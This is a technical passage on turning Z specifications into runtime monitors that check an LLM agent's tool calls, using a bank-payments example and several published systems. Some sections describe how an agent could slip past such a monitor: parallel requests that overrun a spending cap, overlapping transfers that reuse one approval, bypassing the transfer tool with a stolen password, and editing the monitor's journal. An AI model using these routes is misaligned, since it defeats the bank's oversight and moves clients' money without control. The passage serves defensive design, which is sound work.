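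In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Eitan Farchi of IBM Research tested a language model's drafting on Z itself. ChatGPT worked from a description, in English and light mathematics, of an online bank where each account has one owner and a transfer goes through if the source account holds enough money. ChatGPT wrote a 106-line simulation with three users and six accounts, and then a proof that transfers preserve the total amount of money. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the program grew to 265 lines but the proof stayed essentially the same.

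The simulation also compared the total before and after transfers. A run without a violation might have missed the cases that could cause one, so Farchi asked ChatGPT what a run should cover. ChatGPT proposed five requirements, such as including both successful and failed transfers, and according to its program's output, the run met all of them.

The Z schemas came after the code. ChatGPT's first version required the source account to belong to the source user, but Farchi found the notation cumbersome and asked for Z only at the interfaces, with the rest of the description left as it was. The ownership condition then remained in the surrounding text but not in the schemas. The transfer schema declared a source user and a source account without connecting them, so it allowed a debit from an account the user didn't own. The conservation proof couldn't reveal this because the total doesn't depend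 on who owns the accounts. Farchi noticed the omission on review and added ownership conditions for both the source and the destination.

In another test, Farchi removed the requirement of sufficient funds. ChatGPT pointed out that the description no longer settled whether balances could become negative. It then proved conservation anyway, using integers instead of natural numbers for the balances. So the proof couldn't have revealed a missing funds check either.

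By this report's own calculation, the corrected schemas still have a gap that the paper doesn't mention. The state schema declares *balances* as a total function from accounts to natural numbers. A successful transfer of a positive amount f requires a balance of at least f, and the failure schema requires a balance below f. As with Transfer, no after-state exists if the source and destination are the same account. If that account holds at least f, the failure schema doesn't apply either, so the specification gives no result.

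The simulation should often generate a transfer from an account to itself. Farchi's prompt has the program choose a user and one of that user's two accounts at random, once for the source and once for the destination. If the draws are uniform and independent, the users match one time in three, and the accounts then match one time in two. About 1 in 6 transfers would be from an account to itself, and the probability of at least one in 20 transfers is 97%. But a program that subtracts f and then adds it back leaves the total unchanged, so the simulation's check would pass. ChatGPT's coverage requirements include transfers between distinct accounts, but not a transfer from an account to itself.

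The schema for carrying out scheduled transfers, which *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* shows only in its appendix, has more serious faults, again according to calculations made for this report. For every due, funded transfer, the schema requires *balances′* to equal the old balances with only that transfer applied. If there are two different transfers like this at once, *balances′* must equal two different tables, the same conflict as between Transfer and CountFee. If there are none, nothing restricts *balances′*, so the schema allows money to be created. The conservation theorem is therefore false for this schema. Its proof treats the schema as a series of ordinary updates, which was the intended meaning but is not what the predicate requires.

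Human review missed another error when ChatGPT chose the interfaces itself. ChatGPT proposed an invariant under which two accounts with the same owner must be the same account, so each user can have only one. Farchi counts this invariant among the parts that ChatGPT got right, but it leaves a bank with six accounts and three users without a valid state. ProZ would find no initial state for that bank, and stepping through the scheduled-transfer schema would show balances changing when nothing was due. This is one person's case study with a model from early 2026, so it shows that such mistakes can get past both a proof and a human review, but not how often current models make them.

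### How much work the drafting takes

Teams that write policies in other formal languages also combine a model's draft with human correction. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the rules for an airline, a shop and a set of file and document tasks in 24, 33 and 41 formulas, respectively. One airline formula requires a check, before the agent cancels a reservation, that none of its flights has departed. After a language model drafted the formulas, the researchers went through each policy clause by clause to confirm that every enforceable rule about changing data was covered by at least one formula. This took a few hours per domain. When they audited their results, they still had to correct wrongly encoded rules and add missing ones.

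LeanGuard's 45 rules take up 583 lines of Lean, about 13 per rule, so one reviewer can read the whole policy. Sankar and colleagues also used a model to write the draft and corrected it by hand. They formalized only the parts of the written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce, and made two rules stricter than the original text.

*NOMOS* describes a compiler that automates more of the correction. People first prepare a vocabulary of conditions, such as "the user has logged in", and a program to evaluate each one. For each condition, they also record which tools can make it true and which arguments it reads. The compiler splits the written policy into clauses and uses a language model only to match each clause to a condition and the tools it should restrict. It runs the model five times and keeps the matches that appear in a majority of runs.

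Before the vote, the compiler checks each candidate rule against the tools' declared interfaces. It produced 79 candidates for an airline policy and reduced them to 10 rules. For a retail policy, it produced 53 and reduced them to 5. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates, but 29 of the airline candidates and 7 of the retail ones had structural defects. For example, the compiler turned the instruction to authenticate the user first into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the login tools. It repaired the rule by exempting those tools.

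The payments agent could have the same problem with the rule "look up the balance before doing anything". If a drafter applied it to both tools, BalanceEnquiry would itself require an earlier balance enquiry. Fuzz would accept the schemas, and the conservation proof would succeed because no money could move. In ProZ, the author would see that the agent can get only refusals. The compiler in *NOMOS* would also catch this rule, but it checks for deadlock one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. A search over the whole specification can find such pairs.

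These checks are still necessary with a stronger model. When a frontier model drafted rules for the same compiler, 6 of its 91 candidate rules read an argument that the tool didn't have. Another rule would have refused every call to any of the 14 airline tools.

### What the owner meant

A rule can pass structural checks and still mean the wrong thing. One clause in a telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. According to *NOMOS*, the compiler turned this into a ban on sending a request while a bill *was* overdue. The rule passed the structural checks, but replaying recorded conversations showed that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay is less likely to expose a rule that is only slightly too broad. The rule compiled from "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" passed both the structural checks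 and the replay, although it restricts more than the sentence does.

Sankar and colleagues describe LeanGuard's guarantee as relative to the reviewed specification, and the same applies to a guarantee based on Z. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, identifies substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. Proofs and solver queries can test a specification against a stated property, but somebody has to choose that property and may choose the wrong one.

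The rule for the payments agent was "transfer no more than 5,000 in a session". The fraud manager who wrote it may have meant 5,000 a day, assuming that clients log in once a day. The present specification lets the agent send 10,000 in a day if Mira logs in twice, and none of the checks would detect this, because the specification has no variable for the date and nobody has stated a daily limit as a property. The author can find the mistake by asking the fraud manager a question that requires no knowledge of Z: "Mira's agent sends 5,000 at nine o'clock. She logs in again at ten, and it sends another 5,000. Should the bank allow that?"

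## Turning schemas into a check that runs on every call

While the agent is running, the monitor has to decide each tool call quickly, using the facts it has. This requires a program that takes the before-state and the call's arguments and always returns an answer, but not every Z predicate can be turned into such a program.

### Predicates that a program can evaluate

Evaluating the calculated precondition of Transfer takes two table lookups, an addition and a few comparisons. Evaluating its definition, *∃ Bank′ • Transfer*, directly would mean searching infinitely many possible tables of balances for a valid after-state. The one-point rule removed the quantifier, so the calculation that exposed the hidden conditions also made the precondition executable.

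A quantifier can stay if it ranges over a finite set whose members the monitor can list. For example, "None of Mira's accounts is frozen" becomes a loop over her accounts. A quantifier over the accounts at all the world's banks can't stay because, although that set is finite, no monitor has a list of its members.

Now suppose the agent gets a third tool, which installs filters on the messages that the bank sends to Mira. A filter is a short program, written by the agent, that hides some messages. The bank doesn't want any filter to hide a security alert:

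```
∀ t : TEXT • t ∈ alerts ⇒ t ∉ hidden(filter?)
```

Here *alerts* is the set of all texts that begin with "SECURITY ALERT", and *hidden(filter?)* is the set of texts that the filter hides. A program can test any one text, but there are infinitely many. A search will eventually find a hidden alert if the filter is unsafe, but it will never end if the filter is safe, so the monitor can never allow the call. Someone could prove that a simple keyword filter is safe, but no method works for every filter that an agent could write.

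A bounded version replaces TEXT with *sent*, the finite set of messages that the bank has already sent to Mira:

```
∀ t : sent • t ∈ alerts ⇒ t ∉ hidden(filter?)
```

This check always finishes, but it gives less protection. A filter that hides every message about the shop will pass if no past alert mentioned the shop, and it will then hide a later alert about a suspicious payment there. It is better to let the agent install any filter and have the monitor test each message just before a filter would hide it. The monitor then only has to test one message at a time, and it gives the protection the original rule required.

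### Whether specifications should be executable

Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against restricting specification languages to what a computer can execute. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, summarizes their four arguments. Requiring a specification to be executable limits what its author can express. Proving a general property is more powerful than running individual tests. An executable specification may tie programmers to one algorithm, or to one result where several would do. A program is easier to verify against an abstract specification than against another program with different data structures.

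Fuchs thought that incorrect software was a more serious problem than limited expressiveness, and wanted users to try out a specification before anyone built the system. To show that little expressiveness would be lost, Fuchs rewrote Hayes and Jones's own examples in a logic programming language. Their definition of the greatest common divisor requires that no natural number be a larger common divisor. Fuchs searched only the numbers up to the first input, which gives the same result because no divisor of a positive number exceeds that number. Hayes and Jones had doubted that such a bound would always be easy to find. Fuchs replied that an "educated guess" could always make the search stop.

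A permission check can safely guess only if a wrong guess refuses the call. Stopping a search early can cause a wrong refusal when the rule requires *some* record to exist, but it can cause a wrong permission when the rule requires *every* text to pass a test, as the message filter does.

Fuchs's versions could also be slow. One sorts a list by generating its possible orderings until it finds a sorted one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orderings, but checking whether a given list is sorted takes 19 comparisons. A monitor only has to check the call, because the agent supplies it.

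The precondition of a permission therefore has to be executable, as Fuchs wanted, and run quickly. Much of the rest need not be executable, as Hayes and Jones argued. A postcondition that accepts any unused confirmation number shouldn't prescribe how the bank picks one. It is also worth proving that nobody except the client loses money, in any bank and any state, even though no program could test every case.

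### Four languages for the check

The language closest to Z is {log}, pronounced "setlog", which treats sets and tables as basic values. Cristiá and Rossi (2021), in *{log}*, explain how to translate Z schemas into it. Each schema becomes a clause, which is a named condition on a list of arguments. Names in {log} can't contain primes or question marks, so *spent′* becomes Spent_ and *amount?* becomes Amount_i. Following these conventions, the precondition of Transfer could look like this:

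```
mayTransfer(Balance, Owner, Spent, Client, From_i, To_i, Amount_i) :-
    0 =< Amount_i &
    apply(Owner, From_i, Client) &
    apply(Balance, From_i, Funds) &
    Amount_i =< Funds &
    Spent + Amount_i =< 5000 &
    (From_i neq To_i or Amount_i = 0).
```

The condition *apply(F, X, Y)* holds when the table F maps X to Y, and *neq* means "is not equal to". The first condition is there because {log}, like Z, has a type for integers but none for natural numbers.

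With 8,000 in the account and 4,000 already spent, {log} returns "no" for a transfer of 2,000. It doesn't distinguish inputs from outputs, so a query can also leave the amount open. {log} should then return a constraint, here that the amount lies between 0 and 1,000. The monitor could pass this constraint to the model with the refusal.

Developers can also prove properties of the same text. Cristiá, Capozucca and Rossi (2025) demonstrate this in *{log}* with a one-line program that finds the smallest member of a set. Given {9, −3, 5, 1, 8}, it returns −3. To prove that a subset can't have a smaller minimum than the set containing it, they have {log} search for a counterexample. It returns "no", which means that none exists for finite sets of any size. This works automatically only for classes of formulas that {log} has a procedure to decide, but those classes cover a good deal. *An Automatically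 Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* reports hundreds of automatic proofs about a Z specification translated into {log}. But Cristiá and colleagues present {log} programs mainly as prototypes, from which developers can generate tests for a faster implementation in another language.

In Lean, an author can state far more but usually has to help with the proofs. The conditions in a LeanGuard policy are ordinary Lean definitions, so the monitor runs the same code that the theorems are about. Sankar and colleagues also defined the meaning of a policy separately, in temporal logic, and proved that the program's decision agrees with this definition for every possible history of calls. Lean checks the proofs when it builds the policy, so checking them doesn't delay any calls. A script rejects any theorem that depends on *sorry*, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

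Dafny is a programming language that lets programmers attach preconditions, postconditions and invariants to code. An SMT solver proves that the code meets them, if the programmer supplies enough intermediate steps. Of the four, Cedar can express the least.

| Language | What it can state | What it can run | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Conditions on one request, with no after-state | Every policy | Differences between policies, automatically |
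| Lean | Almost any mathematics, including conditions on past calls | Conditions written as computable definitions | Whatever the author can prove, with partial automation |
| Dafny | Preconditions, postconditions and invariants of a program | The program | That the program meets its conditions, automatically if the author supplies enough steps |
| {log} | Before- and after-states made of finite sets, tables and integers | The specification itself | Properties in its decidable classes, automatically |

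A bank could express Transfer's precondition in any of these languages, but its postconditions in any except Cedar.

Translating a schema can introduce mistakes, such as < where the schema has ≤. To catch them, a program can run the translated check, with the cap reduced to 5, on all 29,700 combinations of state and call in the previous section's small bank, and compare each result with the original schema's.

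### Checking a plan

SOTERIA, the system for which He and colleagues formalized airline and shop rules, checks an agent's plan before any tool runs, then checks each call and its result. The language model writes the plan as a small program in which each step makes at most one tool call and conditions called guards determine the next step.

The verifier works through the plan while maintaining a predicate that describes everything known at each point. After each tool call, it adds the tool's postcondition to this predicate. Before the next call, it has to prove:

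```
what is known ∧ guard  ⇒  precondition of the next tool
```

This implication must hold in every situation consistent with what is known, whereas sequential composition in Z requires only one suitable intermediate state. A verifier would reject the earlier plan to pay a shop in two instalments of 2,500, because a fee on the first could leave too little room for the second. A monitor checking one call at a time might allow the first instalment and then refuse the second.

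In He and colleagues' main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123. The airline allows this only if none of the flights has departed and, in the simplified version, the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The model submits this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the result is at most 24, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, stop without cancelling.

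SOTERIA first uses Dafny to check that the plan can't get stuck. The guards "at most 24" and "more than 24" cover every case. If the first had been "less than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have had no next step.

The plan never checks whether a flight has departed. The cancellation tool's precondition doesn't catch this, because in SOTERIA a tool's contract covers only the inputs and outputs of a single call. The verifier catches it using a log of calls that exists only within the proof. The airline's rule requires every cancellation in the log to have an earlier flown-flights check on the same reservation, confirming that no flights had departed. At the end of the cancelling branch, the log contains a cancellation but no such check, so Dafny reports a failure and SOTERIA identifies the broken rule for the planner. The corrected plan makes the check right after the lookup. A Z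 author could keep the log in the state as a history variable, and the rule would then become part of the cancellation tool's precondition.

A verified plan still needs the later checks, because the proof assumes that the tools meet their contracts, and the model carrying out the plan may depart from it. SOTERIA also rejects plans with loops and limits how long the solver may work on each step. In the main tests, the planner could retry up to eight times, after which SOTERIA could fall back on a partly verified plan.

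### Checking each call before it runs

Before each call, SOTERIA's monitor evaluates the tool's precondition on the actual arguments. It then adds the proposed call, still without a result, to the record of completed calls and evaluates the policy rules on the extended record. Because the record is finite, the monitor can check a condition such as "for every cancellation" with a loop and doesn't need a solver. It uses an index to find which rules concern which tool.

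If the agent tries to cancel RES123 before checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the check must come first. Once the check confirms that no flights have departed, the monitor allows the cancellation.

He and colleagues also describe a stricter mode, which runs only fully verified plans and blocks any call outside them. Suppose the customer also asks about another reservation, and the agent tries to look it up just before cancelling. The lookup breaks no rule, so the ordinary mode allows it, but the strict mode blocks it because it isn't the next step in the plan. A bank might accept this inconvenience for payments.

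The monitor may approve a call and never receive its result. Suppose the agent transfers 2,000 and the connection drops before the bank replies. SOTERIA returns such errors to the model, which can try again. A retry is fine for a lookup, but here it would pay twice if the bank had already moved the money.

LeanGuard handles this case more safely. It records a reservation for each approved call before running the tool. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps the reservation, including any quota used, and doesn't retry the call automatically. For Mira, the 2,000 would count toward the cap until the bank's ledger showed whether the payment went through. Reservations also help when several calls run in parallel, which the next section covers.

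### Checking the result

After each call, SOTERIA checks the result against the tool's postcondition. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation whose status isn't "cancelled", SOTERIA aborts the run. The tool has broken the contract that the proof about the plan assumed, so the proof is no longer reliable.

By this point, however, the tool has already acted. Suppose Mira's account holds 8,000 and the agent requests a transfer of 200, but a faulty tool sends 2,000. The call met every condition of *pre Transfer*. The monitor then detects a balance of 6,000, where the schema requires 7,800. It can stop the agent from using the tool again, but Mira is still short by 1,800.

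A faulty tool may report the wrong result, so the monitor should read the ledger rather than rely on the tool's report. But Transfer's balance line fixes every balance in the bank, so a correct transfer would fail the check if somebody else had paid money into Tom's account in the meantime. The monitor can avoid this by examining the ledger entries that the transfer created rather than the balances.

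The bank can catch a fault earlier by predicting the after-state. It runs the tool on a copy of the ledger, checks the postcondition there, and runs the tool on the real ledger only if the check succeeds. This would catch the transfer of 2,000 if the fault appeared on the copy too. It would miss a fault that depends on something the copy lacks, such as another bank's response or a fee that changes between the two runs.

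A database transaction gives a stronger guarantee. The tool makes its changes provisionally, the monitor checks them, and the database applies all of them or none. This works only if the tool lets the monitor decide whether to commit the changes, and all the effects are inside the database. The bank can discard a provisional change to its own ledger, but not a payment it has sent to another bank or an email someone has read.

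Otherwise, the bank has to compensate by taking a second action to offset the first, such as a refund. Tom may already have withdrawn the money. Even if he hasn't, the agent can't take it back, because the ownership line forbids it to draw on Tom's account. The bank would need a separate correction operation with its own precondition, probably reserved for staff. SOTERIA's abort rule stops the run but doesn't reverse what the tool has done.

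### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a program that sees only the steps taken so far and can stop the next one can enforce only safety properties. If a run breaks a safety property, such as the session cap, the violation appears after finitely many steps and no later step can undo it. Schneider also considered monitors that reject a step and let the system try another, as a tool-call monitor does, instead of ending the run. Letting a monitor also respond this way doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

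In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service but can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop. In the same way, a monitor can keep the payments agent under its cap but can't make it pay the rent.

Checking a plan can catch more violations because it covers future steps. One of SOTERIA's rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and the verifier rejects any plan that omits this step. If the agent abandons an approved plan after writing the file, SOTERIA's check at the end of the task can detect the missing step but can't make it happen.

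A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Meeting a deadline is a safety property because a violation appears after a finite time, but as Schneider notes, a monitor cannot stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013) turned this observation into a general theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

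Basin and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rules. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can enforce the rule by blocking logins during that time. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request, unless the system stops. A monitor can't enforce this rule, because when the time runs out there is no action to block.

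For an agent, this distinction explains why postconditions are harder to enforce than preconditions. A monitor can prevent a tool call, but once the tool is running, the monitor can usually only observe the result. Some invariants have the same problem. Suppose the bank wants Mira's current account always to hold at least 100. The monitor can't stop a card payment that takes the balance to 80. The author should therefore put the limit in Transfer rather than in Bank, as with a cap that the bank may lower during a session, and require each transfer to leave at least 100 in the source account.

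Basin and colleagues' definition of enforceability also requires a program that reaches a decision on every action it intercepts. The message-filter rule fails this requirement when it ranges over all texts. Basin and colleagues prove that an algorithm can determine whether a monitor could enforce a given rule, and construct the monitor if so, when a finite-state machine can describe the rule. They also prove that no algorithm can always determine enforceability for the larger class of rules described by context-free grammars.

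### When the guarantee holds

LeanGuard's guarantee holds only if every consequential call passes through the monitor and the facts the monitor reads are true. A monitor built from Z schemas needs the same two conditions, and its program must also implement the schemas correctly.

The first condition fails if the agent has another way to act. Schneider discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, developers have to find every way the system can send a message, including obscure ones. A payments agent that can also run shell commands might find the bank's password in a file and send a transfer without using the transfer tool. The host should keep the password where only the monitor can use it. The monitor's records also need protection, since an agent that could edit the journal could set *spent* back to 0.

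To meet the second condition, someone has to supply the facts. A monitor can't rely on the Model Context Protocol's optional tool annotations to enforce a rule about private data, for example. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes requiring tool servers to label what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and how far to trust its output. A company could probably trust the labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need something more, such as certification.

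Even the bank's own records can be wrong. If its register lists Tom's account under Mira's name, the monitor will let Mira's agent spend Tom's money up to the cap, and no proof about the monitor's code will reveal the error.

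## Limits on order, totals and parallel calls

An operation schema relates one before-state to one after-state, so a rule about earlier calls works only if the state records them. In the payments specification, *spent* records the running total. But a total doesn't show whether Mira approved a payment, or how many emails the agent has sent in the past hour. For rules like these, the specifier adds a fuller history variable, such as a list of events that each operation adds to.

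### Writing the rules over a log

Suppose the agent can also send emails. The log then has three kinds of event:

```
EVENT ::= approval ⟨⟨ℕ × ACCOUNT × ℕ⟩⟩
        | payment  ⟨⟨ℕ × ACCOUNT × ℕ⟩⟩
        | email    ⟨⟨ℕ⟩⟩

History ≙ [log : seq EVENT]
```

The double brackets hold the data that goes with each kind of event. The first number is always a time in seconds, so *payment(600, shop, 200)* is a payment of 200 to the shop at second 600. To keep the lines short, the events leave out the source account. Here is "approval before payment":

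```
┌─ ApprovedFirst ───────────────────────────────
│ ΔHistory
│ now?, amount? : ℕ
│ to? : ACCOUNT
├───────────────────────────────────────────────
│ ∃ t : ℕ • approval(t, to?, amount?) ∈ ran log
│ log′ = log ⁀ ⟨payment(now?, to?, amount?)⟩
└───────────────────────────────────────────────
```

*ran log* is the set of events in the log, and ⁀ joins two lists. The monitor takes *now?* from its own clock, and only the confirmation screen may add approvals.

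Under this schema, one approval of 200 would cover any number of payments of 200. To make each approval work once, the author can replace the first predicate with a condition that no matching payment comes after the approval:

```
∃ i : dom log; t : ℕ • log(i) = approval(t, to?, amount?) ∧
    (∀ j : dom log; u : ℕ • j > i ⇒ log(j) ≠ payment(u, to?, amount?))
```

A Z sequence maps the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on to its members, so *log(i)* is the event at position i. If Mira approves 200 and the agent pays it, a second request for 200 fails because a payment now follows the only approval.

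"At most three emails an hour" needs a count:

```
┌─ SendEmail ────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
│ ΔHistory
│ now? : ℕ
├────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
│ # {i : dom log | ∃ t : ℕ • log(i) = email(t) ∧ now? − t < 3600} < 3
│ log′ = log ⁀ ⟨email(now?)⟩
└────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
```

After emails at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20, the agent can't send another at 9:50 but can at 10:00. A counter that reset on the hour would be weaker, because it would allow three emails at 9:59 and three more at 10:00. The set contains positions in the log rather than times, because otherwise three emails sent in the same second would count as one.

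For "at most 5,000 in total", the author defines a sum one event at a time:

```
│ total : seq EVENT → ℕ
├──────────────────────────────────────────────────
│ total ⟨⟩ = 0
│ ∀ s : seq EVENT; t, n : ℕ; a : ACCOUNT •
│     total (s ⁀ ⟨payment(t, a, n)⟩) = total s + n ∧
│     total (s ⁀ ⟨approval(t, a, n)⟩) = total s ∧
│     total (s ⁀ ⟨email(t)⟩) = total s
```

Each payment must then satisfy *total log + amount? ≤ 5000*. If the state also keeps *spent*, the invariant *spent = total log* keeps the two values equal. An operation that includes ΔHistory but has no line for *log′* could delete earlier log entries, so it is worth proving that every operation preserves them.

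### Languages with a history built in

In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* introduces it for the AgentCore gateway. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists four operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *formerly within* | A matching event occurred within the time window |
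| *since within* | A condition has held since some event within the window |
| *count* | The number of matching events in the window |
| *sum* | The total of one field over those events |

The gateway records up to three kinds of event for each call: a *request* when it authorizes the call, a *response* when the tool succeeds, and an *error* when the gateway refuses the call or the tool fails. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes this budget rule, shown here with shorter names and without the gateway's address:

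```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (total: Long).
    (sum n for (n: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 5m
        (Action::"transfer_funds"::request{
            eventResource: resource, input.amount: n }
         && tp(t)))) == total
    && total >= 3000
};
```

The rule adds up the transfers requested in the past five minutes, including the current one, and forbids the call if the total reaches 3,000. If each transfer is 1,000, the first two go ahead and the third fails. Mira's cap allows a total of exactly 5,000, so her bank would write *total > 5000*. The bank would also change the window to 24 hours, the longest AWS allows.

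Without the term *tp(t)*, the rule would miss repeated payments. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood builds on metric first-order temporal logic, which describes events and the time between them. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, by Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, explains that this logic works with sets, so two withdrawals of the same amount would merge into one. Two transfers of 1,000 would add up to 1,000, and the agent could repeat the transfer forever. Adding the time point makes the transfers different members of the set, as the positions do in the Z rule for emails.

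Published examples of such rules also contain mistakes. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a private bank that wants to limit trades to 60,000 a session. The rule for this limit is a permit, and so are the rules that require a fresh market price and an approval for large trades. Dogwood, like Cedar, needs only one satisfied permit to allow a call, so if the bank installed these rules together, an agent that had just looked up a price could trade past the limit. The limit rule also adds up an input of the price-lookup tool instead of the value of the trades. The budget rule above is a forbid, so no permit can override it.

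The same bank's approval rule accepts any completed call to the approval tool whose input has the status "approved". An agent with access to that tool could set the status itself. An example in *Temporal policies* tests the tool's output instead, which is safer if the output records a person's decision.

LeanGuard has three operators for testing past events. PREVIOUS tests the preceding relevant event, ONCE looks for any earlier match, and SINCE works much like Dogwood's operator. An author can restrict each to a time window and to events that share a user, conversation or resource. "The previous look at this order" then means the last time the agent looked at that order, even if it has since looked at another. Sankar and colleagues report that 411 of the calls LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench broke a rule about earlier events. Most of these calls came before the agent had authenticated the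 customer or read the record it was trying to change.

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe, has five predicates: Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists. In its language, the approval rule for payments above 2,500 would look like this:

```
Before(transfer(to = a1, amount = n1), n1 > 2500,
       approve(to = a2, amount = n2), a1 == a2 && n1 == n2)
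```

Each transfer above 2,500 needs an earlier approval with the same payee and amount. `Before` can also test the earlier call's output, and this rule should do so because the model writes the inputs. `Before` applies to every matching transfer, but a run with no such transfer satisfies it. `Seq` requires two calls to occur in a given order at least once and doesn't restrict any other calls. None of the five predicates counts calls or adds amounts, but a rule can call a function that reads the tools' records, such as the running total in a bank's database.

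| Rule | Z | Dogwood | LeanGuard | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before payment | Quantifier over the log | *formerly* or *since* | ONCE or SINCE | Before |
| At most three emails an hour | Size of a set | *count* | The author's own function of the history | A function that reads tool records |
| At most 5,000 in total | A defined sum, or *spent* | *sum* | The author's own function of the history | A function that reads tool records |
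| Read the file back eventually | Condition on finishing | Planned | No operator for the future | After |

### Three transfers at once

In Z, an operation is atomic, so Transfer takes the bank from the before-state to the after-state with no state in between. A real transfer begins with a request, which the monitor allows or refuses, and ends with the bank's response, perhaps seconds later. An agent can send several requests before the first response arrives.

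InfoQ recounts an example from AWS in which three transfers of 2,000 arrive together under a cap of 5,000. The outcome depends on which events the rule adds up:

| Step | Sum of responses, plus this transfer | Sum of requests, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 0 + 2,000: allowed | 2,000: allowed |
| Second request | 0 + 2,000: allowed | 4,000: allowed |
| Third request | 0 + 2,000: allowed | 6,000: refused |
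| Responses arrive | The agent has paid 6,000 | The agent has paid 4,000 |

A monitor built from Transfer has the same problem if it updates *spent* only when the bank responds. All three calls satisfy *pre Transfer*, because *spent* is still 0 each time. When the third response arrives, Transfer has no permitted after-state, but the bank has already transferred the money.

Summing requests works only if the monitor records each decision before making the next. If it compared all three requests with the same empty log, it would allow them all. AWS limits each session to one authorization at a time, but the transfers can still overlap.

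AWS's rule for single-use approvals is vulnerable to parallel calls too. It permits a transfer if no transfer has *completed* since the latest approval, so two transfers that start together can both use one approval. AWS explains that the rule can't check for requested transfers instead, because the current request is already in the history and would block itself. A safer condition would refuse a transfer if the transfers requested, including this one, outnumber the approvals. LeanGuard avoids the problem by making a single-use operation unavailable as soon as it records the dispatch, before the tool runs.

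A rule that sums requests can also block transfers that would keep the actual total within the limit. If the bank rejects the second transfer, the request stays in the history, so its 2,000 counts toward the total until the window has passed.

### Reserve and Settle

The Z author can solve both problems by dividing Transfer into two operations. One reserves part of the cap before the call, and the other records the payment when the bank confirms it. The monitor gives each transfer a ticket and keeps a table of the transfers still in progress:

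```
[TICKET]

┌─ Reservations ────────────────────────────────
│ Bank
│ pending : TICKET ⇻ (ACCOUNT × ACCOUNT × ℕ)
│ reserved : ℕ
├───────────────────────────────────────────────
│ reserved = sum(pending)
│ spent + reserved ≤ 5000
└───────────────────────────────────────────────
```

The arrow ⇻ declares a lookup table with finitely many entries, and *sum* adds up the amounts in the table. A session starts with no pending transfers. The new schemas are:

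```
┌─ Reserve ─────────────────────────────────────
│ ΔReservations
│ ΞBank
│ from?, to? : ACCOUNT
│ amount? : ℕ₁
│ ticket! : TICKET
├───────────────────────────────────────────────
│ owner(from?) = client
│ from? ≠ to?
│ amount? ≤ balance(from?)
│ spent + reserved + amount? ≤ 5000
│ ticket! ∉ dom pending
│ pending′ = pending ∪ {ticket! ↦ (from?, to?, amount?)}
└───────────────────────────────────────────────

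┌─ Settle ──────────────────────────────────────
│ ΔReservations
│ ticket? : TICKET
│ from?, to? : ACCOUNT
│ amount? : ℕ₁
├───────────────────────────────────────────────
│ (ticket? ↦ (from?, to?, amount?)) ∈ pending
│ balance′ = balance ⊕ {from? ↦ balance(from?) − amount?,
│                       to? ↦ balance(to?) + amount?}
│ spent′ = spent + amount?
│ owner′ = owner
│ pending′ = pending ∖ {ticket? ↦ (from?, to?, amount?)}
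└───────────────────────────────────────────────
```

Neither schema needs a line for *reserved′*, because the invariant determines it once *pending′* is known. The inputs of Settle come from the bank's ledger. If a faulty tool sends 2,000 when the monitor reserved 200, the ledger entry doesn't match the reservation and Settle can't happen, so the monitor should stop the agent and alert the bank.

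A third schema, Release, handles a transfer that the bank rejects. It removes the entry from *pending* and, through ΞBank, leaves the balances and *spent* unchanged. For a transfer of amount *a*, the operations affect the cap as follows:

| Step | *spent* | *reserved* | *spent + reserved* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve | Unchanged | Rises by *a* | Rises by *a*, but only up to 5,000 |
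| Settle | Rises by *a* | Falls by *a* | Unchanged |
| Release | Unchanged | Falls by *a* | Falls by *a* |

By induction, *spent + reserved* never exceeds 5,000, regardless of the order in which the bank responds. The state schema already guarantees this because it includes the cap. More usefully, the cap can never block Settle, because Settle leaves the sum unchanged. The monitor can therefore always record a payment that it allowed and the bank made as agreed.

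Of the three transfers of 2,000, the first two reserve 4,000 and the monitor refuses the third. If the bank then completes the first and rejects the second, *spent* is 2,000 and *reserved* is 0, so the agent can retry the third successfully. A rule that limits the sum of all requests would still refuse it.

The funds check needs a similar fix. Three parallel transfers of 1,500 fit under the cap and each passes the check in Reserve, but an account holding 4,000 can't cover all three. The bank's ledger would reject the last transfer, and the monitor would then release its reservation. Subtracting pending transfers from the balance in Reserve could prevent the rejected payment.

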